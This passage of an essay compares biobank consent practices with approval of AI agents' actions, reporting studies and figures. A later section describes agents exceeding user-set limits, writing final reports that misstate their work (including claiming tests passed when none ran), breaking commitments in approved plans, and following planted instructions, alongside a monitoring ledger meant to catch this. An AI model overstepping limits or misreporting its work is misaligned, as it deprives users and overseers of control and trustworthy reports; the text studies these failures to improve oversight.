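Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent's agreed scope expired after a set time, and the agent then had to stop until the user confirmed a new one. Biobank consent often has no expiry date, so researchers may rely on one signature for decades while the research, the law and the donor's life change. Some biobanks therefore let donors revise their choices at any time. Others ask donors to consent again when something important changes.

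### Fixed and changeable answers in South Tyrol

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study investigates how genes, environment and habits affect chronic disease in a rural valley in northern Italy. It enrolled 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018 and has used dynamic consent from the start. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) explains that a 2003 Italian privacy law required new, specific consent for each study, but the researchers expected that asking participants again each time would be too costly and burdensome.

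Donors fill in the consent form on a screen at the study centre, with an assistant nearby. The form mixes fixed and changeable answers:

| Subject | What the donor can decide |
|---|---|
| The tests, the family-tree research, the study's purpose, the lack of any economic benefit | Must accept to join |
| Processing and storing data and samples | Must accept to join, and can reverse only by withdrawing |
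| Sharing coded data with research partners or through scientific databases | Free choice, changeable at any time |
| Further contact | Free choice, changeable at any time |
| Data and samples after death or loss of capacity | Continued research, anonymisation or destruction, changeable at any time |
| Learning individual results | Several options, changeable at any time |

If a donor answers "no" to a compulsory question, the assistant explains why the study needs a "yes", and a donor who still refuses cannot join. Donors cannot pick between studies of, say, heart disease and diabetes, because the consent covers whole areas of research. CHRIS is therefore close to broad consent, except that donors can change a few settings and regularly receive news.

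The news comes through a website, newsletters, press releases and public talks, and the study's materials are in German and Italian. Donors can change their answers on a password-protected page or by telephone. The telephone option helps older people who find the website difficult. After about six months, a film replaced most of the spoken explanation that assistants gave at enrolment. It cut the time they spent explaining from around 20 minutes to 5, and the assistants thought donors understood the study better.

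Nearly everyone agreed to share data, 99.7% with research partners and 98.6% through databases. By 2018, only 22 people had changed any answer, about one in 600. They did so between 1 and 2,069 days after consenting, with a median of 18 days. The most common change concerned whether to hear about health findings, and only nine changes concerned data sharing.

The permission to share data is fairly well grounded, because each donor had to answer a separate question about sharing. But asking this question did little to make the data safer. Only 42 people refused to share with partners, so the protection of everyone else's data depends on coding, secure storage and the agreements that bind the recipients.

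### Ten questions that most people never opened

Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian research project, offered couples genetic screening to find out their chance of having a child with a severe inherited condition. The online portal where they enrolled included an optional page of ten questions about future research. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) report the answers in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*.

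Of the 18,212 people in the analysis, 4,288 answered at least one of the questions, and the other 76.5% gave broad consent on a different page. Among those who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their samples and data, 59.2% would let governments use them, and 33.7% would let commercial organisations use them. Only 31.1% said yes to every organisation and every type of research, and 57.5% wanted to be told each time the project shared their information.

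Among portal users who made no choices, 91.3% had never opened the page, so the results do not show that three-quarters of people prefer broad consent. The page was marked optional and sat below the link to the test results, away from the other enrolment steps. Another 86 people used a different version of the form, usually because of a technical problem with the portal, and it presented the same optional questions as a step in enrolment. Of these people, 87.2% answered the questions, compared with 22.6% of those who used the portal without help.

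People were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and 86 is a small number. Still, the gap is so wide that the page's placement probably explains much of it. Haas and colleagues accept that broad consent "was not necessarily an active preference".

The pilot phase gives some idea of what the people who skipped the page might have chosen. Staff sat with 132 people as they enrolled, and all of them answered the questions. About 69% of their answers were "yes", compared with 66% across everyone who answered. So people who had not sought out the questions were about as likely to refuse something as people who had. If that holds for the 13,924 who skipped the page, many of them have given broad consent to uses they would have refused.

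Their consent may still be valid if, as Sheehan argues, people can leave the choice of studies to others. But a biobank should not cite the 76.5% as evidence that people don't mind who uses their data.

### Contentment or inattention

A donor who never changes an answer may be content with it or may have forgotten giving it. A reminder would help distinguish the two, since it should prompt changes mainly from donors who had forgotten.

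In Mackenzie's Mission, 282 people changed their answers a total of 1,785 times. About 60% of the portal users' changes came within an hour of their first answer, so these users were probably still filling in the page. Four-fifths of all changes were people making up their minds, replacing "unsure" with "yes" or "no", and only 168 changes went from "yes" to "no".

Haas and colleagues also looked at what happened after particular events:

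| Event | People who made changes | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving their own test result (within 7 days) | 42 | 202 |
| An email warning that choices would soon become final (over 92 days) | 43 | 219 |
| News of a data breach at a telecommunications company | None apparent | None apparent |
| News of a data breach at a health insurer (within a week) | 1 | 5 |

The increases after the test results and the email support inattention as the explanation, since some people evidently wanted to make changes but did so only when the project contacted them. The test result may have prompted changes partly by bringing people to the portal, where the link to the questions was just below it. The breaches were more directly relevant to the risks of sharing data but led to almost no changes. However, they happened at other companies, and the news reports did not remind anyone that they could revisit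 their research preferences.

The email went to every participant, and 43 people then made changes, about 1% of those who had answered the questions. It is unclear from the study whether most of the others were satisfied or ignored the email.

Contentment is a more plausible explanation in CHRIS, because everyone there had answered every question with help available. But the low rate of change does not prove that donors' views stayed the same. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, a report of interviews with participants in the British EXCEED project, quotes an earlier finding that preferences recorded at enrolment "do not dependably predict long term opinions" of biobank donors. Mascalzoni and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that donors will keep agreeing to share data as the sharing grows. A better test would be to ask a random sample of donors the same questions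 some years later, without showing them their earlier answers. If most gave the same answers, the unchanged records would be much stronger evidence that donors' views had stayed the same.

### Looking for donors ten years later

Donors in CHRIS and Mackenzie's Mission could revise their choices from the beginning. Older studies have only a signed form, so researchers have to find the people who signed it for any use the form does not cover.

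Three lung cancer studies at Wayne State University in Detroit faced this problem after 2008. The US National Institutes of Health had begun to require the researchers it funds to submit de-identified genetic data to a central database called dbGaP, and the studies' original consent forms predated the requirement. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (Cote, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team posted a letter and consent form to 1,833 people, some of whom had not heard from the researchers for ten years. Interviewers telephoned those who had not replied after a month.

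| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in writing | 775 | 42.3% |
| Could not be found | 678 | 37.0% |
| Agreed by telephone but never returned the form | 252 | 13.7% |
| Refused | 98 | 5.3% |
| Too ill to respond | 30 | 1.6% |

The refusal rate of 5.3% understates opposition because the total includes hundreds of people who never heard the question. Of those who gave a definite answer, 11.2% refused. Cote and colleagues compare this with a study of ageing whose researchers had stayed in regular contact with participants. In that study, 86% of the people approached agreed to the same kind of submission, and 11.6% of those who responded refused. The two groups were about equally willing to refuse and differed mainly in how many people the researchers could reach.

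If the Detroit team had treated silence as agreement, it could have submitted data from 1,735 of the 1,833 people, including all 678 it could not find. If those 678 had the same views as the people who answered, about 76 would have refused. The consent of the 252 who agreed by telephone is harder to interpret. Some told interviewers that they had lost or forgotten the form, but Cote and colleagues suspect that others were politely refusing.

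Another 627 donors had died before the search began. The university's ethics board allowed the team to submit their data without consent, and these donors make up 45% of the 1,402 people whose data could go into the database. The CHRIS researchers avoid this difficulty by asking donors in advance what should happen if they die or lose capacity. About 86% allow research to continue, but 4.9% want their data and samples destroyed. Researchers who never asked can't know which of their dead donors would have chosen destruction.

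### What silence can mean

Silence sometimes expresses agreement. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because they heard the question, knew how the chair would interpret silence and could easily have objected. A letter sent to an old address meets none of these conditions, and neither does a notice on a website that donors have no reason to visit.

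A donor who leaves an earlier choice unchanged is in a different position, because the biobank already has their consent. If that consent was valid and covers the new study, it still holds even if the donor stays silent. But if the new study falls outside what the donor agreed to, silence cannot extend the agreement. Many donors seem to agree. *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* found that people were generally open to extending their consent, but often wanted the biobank to ask them, not just inform them. In the ageing study, 67% of those interviewed about re-consent thought it unacceptable for researchers only to notify them, and 40% rejected an opt-out system.

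People whose parents enrolled them in a biobank as children often do not know there is anything to object to, so their silence is especially weak evidence of consent. *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* (Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida, 2025) reports a survey of 41 biobanks, of which 21 replied. Of the respondents, 71.4% thought re-consent was necessary when children in biobanks grow up, but only 3 of the 12 biobanks that held children's samples had obtained it, all in writing and in person. Japanese guidelines do not explicitly require re-consent if the research stays within the parents' broad consent.

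The respondents also disagreed about how to ask. Six favoured an opt-out, four of them with an individual letter or email and two with only a website notice. Five wanted an active "yes", and three said that it depended on the case. The sample is tiny, but the choice of method matters when donors don't know that their tissue is stored. Terui-Kohbata and colleagues cite interviews with 30 young Australians who had cancer as children and whose tissue was in storage. About 70% did not know about the tissue, and 60% thought that researchers should ask permission again in adulthood. Someone who has never heard of a sample cannot agree to its use by failing to object, so with only a website notice, the biobank would still be relying on the parents' consent for most of this group.

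### Whether repeated asking makes answers routine

The usual argument for dynamic consent is that it lets people decide when there is something definite to decide about. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Dynamic consent* that respect for donors means giving them as much control as is reasonably achievable. Through an online platform, a biobank can ask donors about a new project when it arises, and donors can refuse one kind of research without leaving the biobank. The software can also attach donors' choices to their data, so anyone who later receives the data also receives the limits on its use. Claude Code's automatic check, by contrast, can lose a user's restriction in a long conversation.

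In *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013), Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg object that dynamic consent turns the ethical review of research into a task for individuals, and that it may encourage donors to mistake research for treatment. Critics also expect frequent requests to cause consent fatigue, much as permission prompts seem to tire developers. A post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2013) supported the paper's argument and pictured hundreds of thousands of donors bound to a "life-long commission as ethical gate-keepers", voting on projects that used samples they had given decades earlier.

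Kaye and colleagues reply that no donor has to face repeated requests. A donor can use the platform to give broad consent, turn off all updates and return years later if they become curious. Mascalzoni and colleagues add that the feared overload never happened in CHRIS, because the study tells donors about its progress without asking them to approve every project. This answers the complaint about fatigue, but a platform used in this way is mostly a tool for managing broad consent. Its record is therefore not evidence that donors would cope well with a request for every study.

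Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, criticise the more demanding version, in which donors decide on each study. They imagine a donor who rejects a study on a whim, by pressing the wrong button, or because of an unconscious bias against its female leader. The platform would record all three as his choice, although none expresses his considered values. Bruns and Winkler argue that if the aim is to keep donors informed, a biobank can tell them about every study and let them withdraw, without asking for a decision each time.

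Their example is less troubling than it first appears, because a mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken approval. The researchers lose one sample if Melvin presses "reject" by accident, but if he accidentally presses "accept", they use his data without his real agreement. People may also decline to give blood for poor reasons or for none, and researchers must still leave them alone. A biobank can address the bias by deciding which choices to offer, and it need not let donors sort studies by who leads them. But Bruns and Winkler are right that a biobank can inform donors without asking them to decide again, and for studies within a donor's original consent, information is usually enough.

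Meta consent aims to reduce the number of requests by letting people say in advance when they want to be asked. In *Meta consent*, Ploug (2015), who developed the proposal with Søren Holm, suggests that for each type of data and research, people choose between study-by-study requests, broad consent, blanket consent and blanket refusal. Someone might give blanket consent to public research but choose to be asked before any company uses their records. If a project falls into two categories, the stricter choice applies.

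Bruns and Winkler object that if broad consent is too uninformed to be valid, offering it as an option within meta consent does not make it valid. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) had already considered this objection and argued that general information is enough for many people, and those who want more can choose specific consent. That seems a sufficient answer, provided people understand the options. To test whether people could use such a system, Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults to try a smartphone app, and 221 completed it. More than three-quarters found the choices easy to understand, and 89% thought it important to offer them. However, the study relied on people's own reports of understanding, which the trials of consent forms showed to be unreliable. The people who finished were probably also more comfortable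 with technology than most.

The app also doesn't show what should happen to the other 779 people. Ploug suggests reminders, or a default of broad consent for people who never choose. That default would assign a choice to everyone who ignored a system intended to record individual wishes. Mackenzie's Mission suggests that these people could be most of the population.

There is also some doubt that the benefits of dynamic consent outweigh its drawbacks. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, an expert group that considered it for stem-cell research judged the evidence too weak to recommend it widely. The group predicted that researchers would avoid cell lines whose donors might change their minds.

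### Using AI to explain and check

Generative AI could make each request easier to understand. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital record for every sample, stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The record would list the donor's choices and every use of the sample. A language model would read the record and the study documents, then explain the record in language suited to the donor. It could also assess whether the donor has understood. A human researcher would still judge the donor's initial willingness to take part, and broad consent would be the default.

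The comprehension check could be useful at enrolment or re-consent. A model could identify why a donor got an item wrong and explain the point differently, whereas a printed quiz can only show that the answer was wrong. Using a model could also make it practical to check each permission separately. The check would have to test more than whether donors can repeat what they were just told, for instance by describing a new case and asking whether their consent covers it.

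Barnes and colleagues have not tested the system on donors, and Barnes is affiliated with the company AminoChain. The model might also explain a study wrongly, or present it too favourably if the biobank that configures it wants to keep its donors. A more basic problem is that donors would never have to use the system, which Barnes and colleagues regard as an advantage because it avoids fatigue. But most people in Mackenzie's Mission never opened a single page of questions, and better explanations would not help donors who never open the system.

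### When asking again adds weight

Asking donors again can give a biobank a permission it lacks, but only if something relevant has changed. The planned use may go beyond the original consent, as it did when the Detroit data were to go into dbGaP, or a donor who enrolled as a child may have grown up. New facts can also matter. When CHRIS began inviting donors to further studies on the basis of their genes, it revised its question about individual results and explained the options with examples of four diseases. If nothing has changed, another request takes up donors' attention without adding to what they have permitted.

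The request also has to reach the person. Posting a letter or publishing a notice does not show that it did, so a biobank should record whom it reached separately from who replied. In Detroit, the researchers located 72% of the white donors but only 56% of the Black donors, and 68% of the women but only 49% of the men. Once located, people in these groups agreed at broadly similar rates. Answers were missing mostly because the researchers could not reach the donors, even after spending about $48 per person. Regular contact from the start would have helped, as it did in the ageing study.

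Some people will never answer, so the biobank needs a default that does not wrong them. For a use outside the original consent, the safest default is to exclude these donors from the new use and let the old permission continue. The Detroit team followed this rule for living donors, keeping their data out of dbGaP unless they signed, but it did not have to destroy the samples or abandon the original research. A database that leaves out people who are hard to find will represent some groups poorly, which limits its scientific value. An ethics committee may decide that the research is valuable enough to go ahead without the missing answers, but the permission then comes from the committee, not the donors.

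An AI agent that reaches the limit of what the user agreed to can follow the same rule by waiting for the user's reply. Waiting is usually safe when the agent is about to buy a ticket or send a file, but it may be dangerous when the agent has moved half of a customer database and the user has gone to bed. For a task like that, the user has to approve a safe stopping point before the work begins.

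## An approval screen that shows what earlier steps add up to

An agent that stops and waits for a reply still has to show the user what a "yes" would permit. In the invoice case, the prompt did not show that report.csv held raw invoice rows instead of the totals the user had allowed.

If the agent had put totals in report.csv, the prompt would have been identical. A user who sees only the prompt can't tell the harmful request from the harmless one, however carefully they read, so approval is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1).

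An agent can overstep the user's limits even without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered both a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The most capable models overstepped their limits in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

### A record of what each file came from

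In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a design for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A recorder outside the agent logs every operation with its actual arguments and effects. A tracker then works out which files came from which, and who received copies or gained access. When the agent reads several inputs and writes a new file, the tracker keeps the ancestry of all of them:

ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ … ∪ ancestry of input k

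Before a consequential action, the system predicts its effect, for example that the auditor would receive a file derived from raw invoice rows. It compares this effect with the user's limits and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means the record is incomplete, so the system does not treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

The recorder does not use the agent's own account of its work, because such accounts can be incomplete or false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the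 log contained no test run.

The approval screen follows four design rules:

| Rule | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Restate the user's limit | "Summary totals only", in the user's own words |
| Show the exact action | Sending report.csv to the auditor, as the recorder logged it |
| State the combined effect | The file came from raw invoice rows, and the auditor would receive it |
| Let the user check each claim | Links to the steps behind the statement, with any gaps in the evidence marked |

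The screen does not show whether the effect is within the limit, so the user has to compare the two. This can take some work, because a proper file of totals also comes from raw invoice rows. The user may have to open the linked steps to see whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

The screen also affects what an approval can authorise. A user who has read the limit, understood the effect and still approves has knowingly made an exception to their own rule. Their approval therefore has more normative weight, at least for data over which they have authority.

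### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What the user saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Likelihood ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
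| Exact action | The tool's actual arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The user's limit and all earlier steps as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged by the four rules | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

The ratio for the ledger is 0.242 / 0.858, or about 0.28. In the invented example with 10 harmful actions in 1,000, approval on the ordinary prompt would lower the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.6%, and approval on the ledger to about 0.28%.

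Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the ordinary prompt and the full log, and by another 8.3 points (10 approvals out of 120) when the ledger rearranged the same facts. After statistical adjustment, this last difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The interval includes zero, so the ledger may be no better than the log at stopping harmful requests. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger, since the interval for the 5.4-second saving just excludes zero.

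The ledger also did not help with the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. The numbers are small, but a summary of earlier steps ought to be most useful in these cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that users may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

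People would probably do worse with any of these screens in everyday use. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert through a session of about 20 minutes. Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many routine ones, approved it 86% of the time. The ledger also takes longer to read. At the median reading times, a developer with 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the ledger and 27 with an ordinary prompt. Developers are unlikely to keep that up, which is a reason to reserve the ledger for actions that are hard to undo.

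### How often the ledger finds the problem

The volunteers saw correct statements about each file's history, but in use the system has to work these out itself. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 scripted violations and 120 matching harmless actions. It flagged 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for 6 and allowed 7. Of the harmless actions, it allowed 113. The likelihood ratio of an "allowed" verdict is therefore:

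likelihood ratio = (7/120) / (113/120) ≈ 0.06

This is much better than the 0.28 that people achieved with the ledger's screen, though the two tests used different cases. The system can also use the verdict to block actions without asking anyone. Two small open models carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs with planted instructions. When the system blocked everything marked "violation" or "unknown", those numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

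The full version of the system caught 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 37.5% without the user's own limit. A general warning about sensitive data is much less useful than knowing that this user wanted totals only.

Performance also depends on a complete record. When the researchers hid part of the record, detection of the same violations fell to 63.8%, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That seems a sensible use of human attention, but nobody has yet measured how well people judge those cases.

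### False confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident in a wrong decision. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The participants used a standard trace of the agent's steps for half the tasks and a new display for the rest. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

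When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. But when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the study had so few people.

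The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, even when the assessment was wrong. The ledger avoids this fault because it doesn't use the agent's account and shows no verdict. In the experiment with 80 people, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but every statement those people saw was true. If the tracker missed the link between report.csv and the raw rows, the screen would look tidy but omit the crucial fact, and the user might trust it more than a plain prompt. Hossain and colleagues say a study with deliberately wrong summaries is needed.

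As in the trials of consent forms, a study of plan review found that feeling ready to agree was a poor guide to understanding. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, built a tool that lays out a coding agent's plan with its assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets developers comment on each part. Sixteen developers used both this tool and their agent's ordinary plan mode. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan they had reviewed with the tool, rating their willingness at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly.

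### When the agent should ask

Even a good screen is of little use if it appears too late, and users cannot be relied on to step in at the right moment. Interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that users often do not notice when they have stopped checking.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. Checking after every step is tedious, but a late check may reveal an early mistake that has spoiled everything after it. In simplified form, the cost of waiting until the next check is:

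expected time = time to check + chance of an error × (time to find and correct it + time to redo the work)

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps between checks. If each step succeeds 91% of the time, the chance that all steps are correct is about 69% for four steps and 32% for twelve. The model computes which set of checks gives the lowest total time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedules with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedules cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Tasks took about 29% less time when the agent made its mistake early, but 4.5% more when it made its mistake late, because of the extra checks.

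The model accounts only for time, so it is a poor guide to actions that cannot be undone. An agent can redo a shopping basket, but it cannot take back raw invoices once the auditor has read them. Such actions need a check beforehand, even if the agent is usually right. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work.

The model also assumes that once the user has confirmed one step, all earlier steps are correct. That would be a mistake in the invoice case. A user who checked just after the agent selected the raw rows would rightly see no problem, because the agent needs those rows to calculate the totals. The selection becomes a problem only when the agent copies the rows into a file for the auditor. The ledger therefore has to keep every step of the task, including those the user has already confirmed.

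### When the action changes after approval

An agent may also change an action after the user approves it but before it runs. The ledger ties each approval to the arguments the user reviewed and checks the action again if those arguments change. The approval should apply to one version of a file, because if it covered only the file name, the agent could overwrite report.csv after the approval and send different contents under the same name.

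Plans are harder to specify fully, since an agent has to fill in many details as it works. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans that the developers had accepted, without supervision. They then checked whether the agents kept 51 commitments that the developers had asked for during review. The agents kept 42 and broke 9. They kept 31 of 33 commitments in plans from the new tool and 11 of 18 in plans from the ordinary mode, so the developers' greater willingness to approve the tool's plans may have been partly justified. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, so the tests alone would not have revealed the broken commitments. One agent used a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out.

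Felder and colleagues argue that an agent should ask for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. Asking after every departure from the plan would produce too many requests. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps, and departing from the plan did not predict whether developers later had to change the agent's code.

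A better reason to ask again is that the action will now do something different. If the agent adds a recipient or puts new data in the file, the earlier approval no longer covers the action. If it only edits the file in a different order, another prompt adds nothing, just as a biobank gains nothing by repeating a request when nothing relevant has changed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a similar rule for an agent's reviews of its own work, where the agent reuses a completed review as long as the evidence behind it is unchanged.

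### Consequences that nobody has predicted

The ledger can add up only the consequences in its record, and some harms do not appear in the record of any single task. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If it offers different times because the user has a confidential interview, its choices depend on information it should not use. Each message looks proper, and you can see the pattern only by comparing the times it offered with those it would have offered if the user had been busy for another reason.

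Other harms are missing because nobody yet knows they are possible. Geneticists, like the user in the invoice case, once treated summary figures as the safe part of the data to share. Then Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to detect one person's DNA in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. As *Consent and Internet-Enabled Human Genomics* explains, someone who has a person's genetic data can in theory tell from a group's summary figures alone whether that person belonged to the group. According to *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, the Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health removed access to genomic datasets in 2008. If an agent had asked to publish such figures a year earlier, a ledger would have correctly shown that only totals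 were leaving, and a rule of "summary totals only" would have allowed it.

Once researchers understand a danger of this kind, a system can keep count of it. Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese Beacon*, describe a service that tells researchers whether a dataset contains a particular genetic variant. A single "yes" reveals little, but someone who already has a person's genome could ask about one rare variant after another until the answers show that the person is in the dataset. If a variant has frequency *f* in the population and the dataset holds *N* people, the chance of a "yes" when that person is absent is:

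1 − (1 − *f*)^(2*N*)

In a dataset of 1,000 people, if a variant makes up one in 10,000 copies of the gene, the chance that at least one person carries it is about 18%. If the person were absent, two independent answers would both be "yes" only about 3% of the time, so two "yes" answers are strong evidence that the person is in the dataset.

The Portuguese service therefore gives each user a budget for every donor. Each new "yes" uses some of it, and a "yes" for a rarer variant uses more. When an answer would exceed the budget for any donor, the service leaves the variant out of the results. This protects donors without asking them to judge a long series of harmless-looking questions. But the budget works only if each person has a single account, and it does not stop several users from pooling their answers.

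## UK Biobank and consent to an institution's decisions

The Portuguese service's query budget protects donors only if the people who run the service set a sensible limit and enforce it. Most biobank donors likewise depend on an institution to make decisions about their data that they will never see. UK Biobank is a good test of this arrangement because half a million people joined it on a broad consent, and a regulator, outside critics and its own board have since examined how it uses that consent.

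### Tissue kept with medical records

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 in England, Scotland and Wales. They gave blood and urine, answered questions about their lives, and agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health through their medical records. For some participants, hospital laboratories also hold tissue kept from biopsies. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when UK Biobank wanted to use this tissue about 15 years later.

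UK Biobank's ethics council asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, how researchers might get access to donors' stored tissue. UK Biobank also supplied a survey of its donors. About half of the respondents had not realised that their records might include tissue, and some did not remember agreeing to any access to them. The Authority replied that consent should be a positive act, and that donors should not be surprised by how researchers use their contributions. It thought further consent might be necessary because the consent form did not mention stored tissue.

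The form's wording supports that doubt. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025), a philosophical critique of UK Biobank, quotes one clause covering medical records and "other information about me" and a separate clause covering "my blood and urine samples". Donors who read both could reasonably have concluded that a record meant information, and that researchers would use no part of their bodies except blood and urine. But someone who had already given blood for genetic research and access to a lifetime of records might not consider the use of a skin slide a new kind of intrusion.

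### What donors thought they had agreed to

Thompson and colleagues, working for UK Biobank's ethics committee, held 12 focus groups with 94 donors between November 2022 and August 2023. In sessions of about 90 minutes, donors imagined a skin biopsy and then discussed what a laboratory might keep and who could use it.

Some donors had never thought about stored tissue but supported its use once they heard about it. They saw no need for separate consent because they felt they had already given access to their whole record. They also thought repeated requests would waste money, slow research and inconvenience people until they dropped out. One predicted that if UK Biobank asked every time, "people will get bored and just go yeah it's OK". Claude Code users seem to respond to permission prompts in much the same way.

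The donors left decisions about research to UK Biobank because they thought it understood the science and ethics better than they did. Thompson and colleagues conclude that donors see consent as the "opening act" of a relationship, which the biobank must sustain by telling them what it is doing. In their view, this relationship matters more than the exact wording of the consent form.

The donors' trust was conditional. One was happy with access "provided that there is a review of the purpose", and contrasted this with blind trust. Others mentioned UK Biobank's frequent reminders that they could withdraw. One was reassured that "there hasn't been any scandal about Biobank that I've noticed". Another said of the ethical safeguards that "if there were breaches in that, then there would be a problem".

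### Whether engaged volunteers can speak for the rest

These donors volunteered through UK Biobank's website and were unpaid, so they probably liked the project more than most. A UK Biobank employee attended every group to answer questions at the end, which may have discouraged criticism. Of the 94 donors, 90 were white and 65 had been to college or university. As a group, they resembled UK Biobank's donors as a whole in age, education and ethnicity, but people with similar backgrounds can still differ in how much they trust an institution.

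The sample was also small. Even if the 94 people had been chosen at random and none had objected to the use of stored tissue, as many as 3% of all donors might still object, or about 13,000 of the 425,000 people UK Biobank can contact. Focus groups are good for learning how people reason, but they cannot rule out a minority of that size.

Even a perfect survey could not settle the matter, because one donor's willingness does not waive another donor's rights. The groups can help interpret the original agreement if they show what donors generally took "medical records" to mean. But people who learn about stored tissue at a meeting and approve of it are mainly saying what they would accept now. If half of all donors did not know the tissue existed, those donors can hardly have had it in mind when they signed. Donors elsewhere have also wanted more say, and most of those interviewed in the ageing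 study thought notice alone was not enough.

A reasonable middle course would be to write to every donor about the tissue and offer an easy way to refuse. This would address the surprise that worried the Authority and cost much less than collecting half a million new signatures. But donors who never replied would not have performed the positive act that the Authority described, so their permission would still depend on how one reads the original form.

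### Who should have authority over the research

The focus groups' views fit the idea of consent for governance, in which donors agree to how decisions will be made rather than to each use. Its defenders include the bioethicists Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord. According to *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, which examines biobanks in Malaysia, Boers and colleagues think broad consent should inform donors about the biobank's governance, including its risks and benefits. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* adds that people should deliberate before joining, and that the committee overseeing the research should include participants. Biobanks can easily fail to meet these conditions in practice. The Malaysian study's informants all said that biobanks there used broad consent, but they described something closer to blanket consent.

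Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, argue that authority over such research belongs with researchers and the bodies that govern them. They criticise dynamic and meta consent, which let donors shape the terms on which they take part. They argue that donors must be free to join or stay out, but that this freedom doesn't entitle them to design the choices on offer. An airline passenger decides whether to fly, but cannot change the destination once the plane has left the gate. Volunteers on an overseas aid project accept the organisers' programme because the people it helps depend on them to keep their commitments. Customers in a sandwich shop do choose every filling, because the shop exists to satisfy their tastes. Sheehan and colleagues think research is more like the aid project, since it serves future patients,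 requires expertise and suffers when participants change their terms midway.

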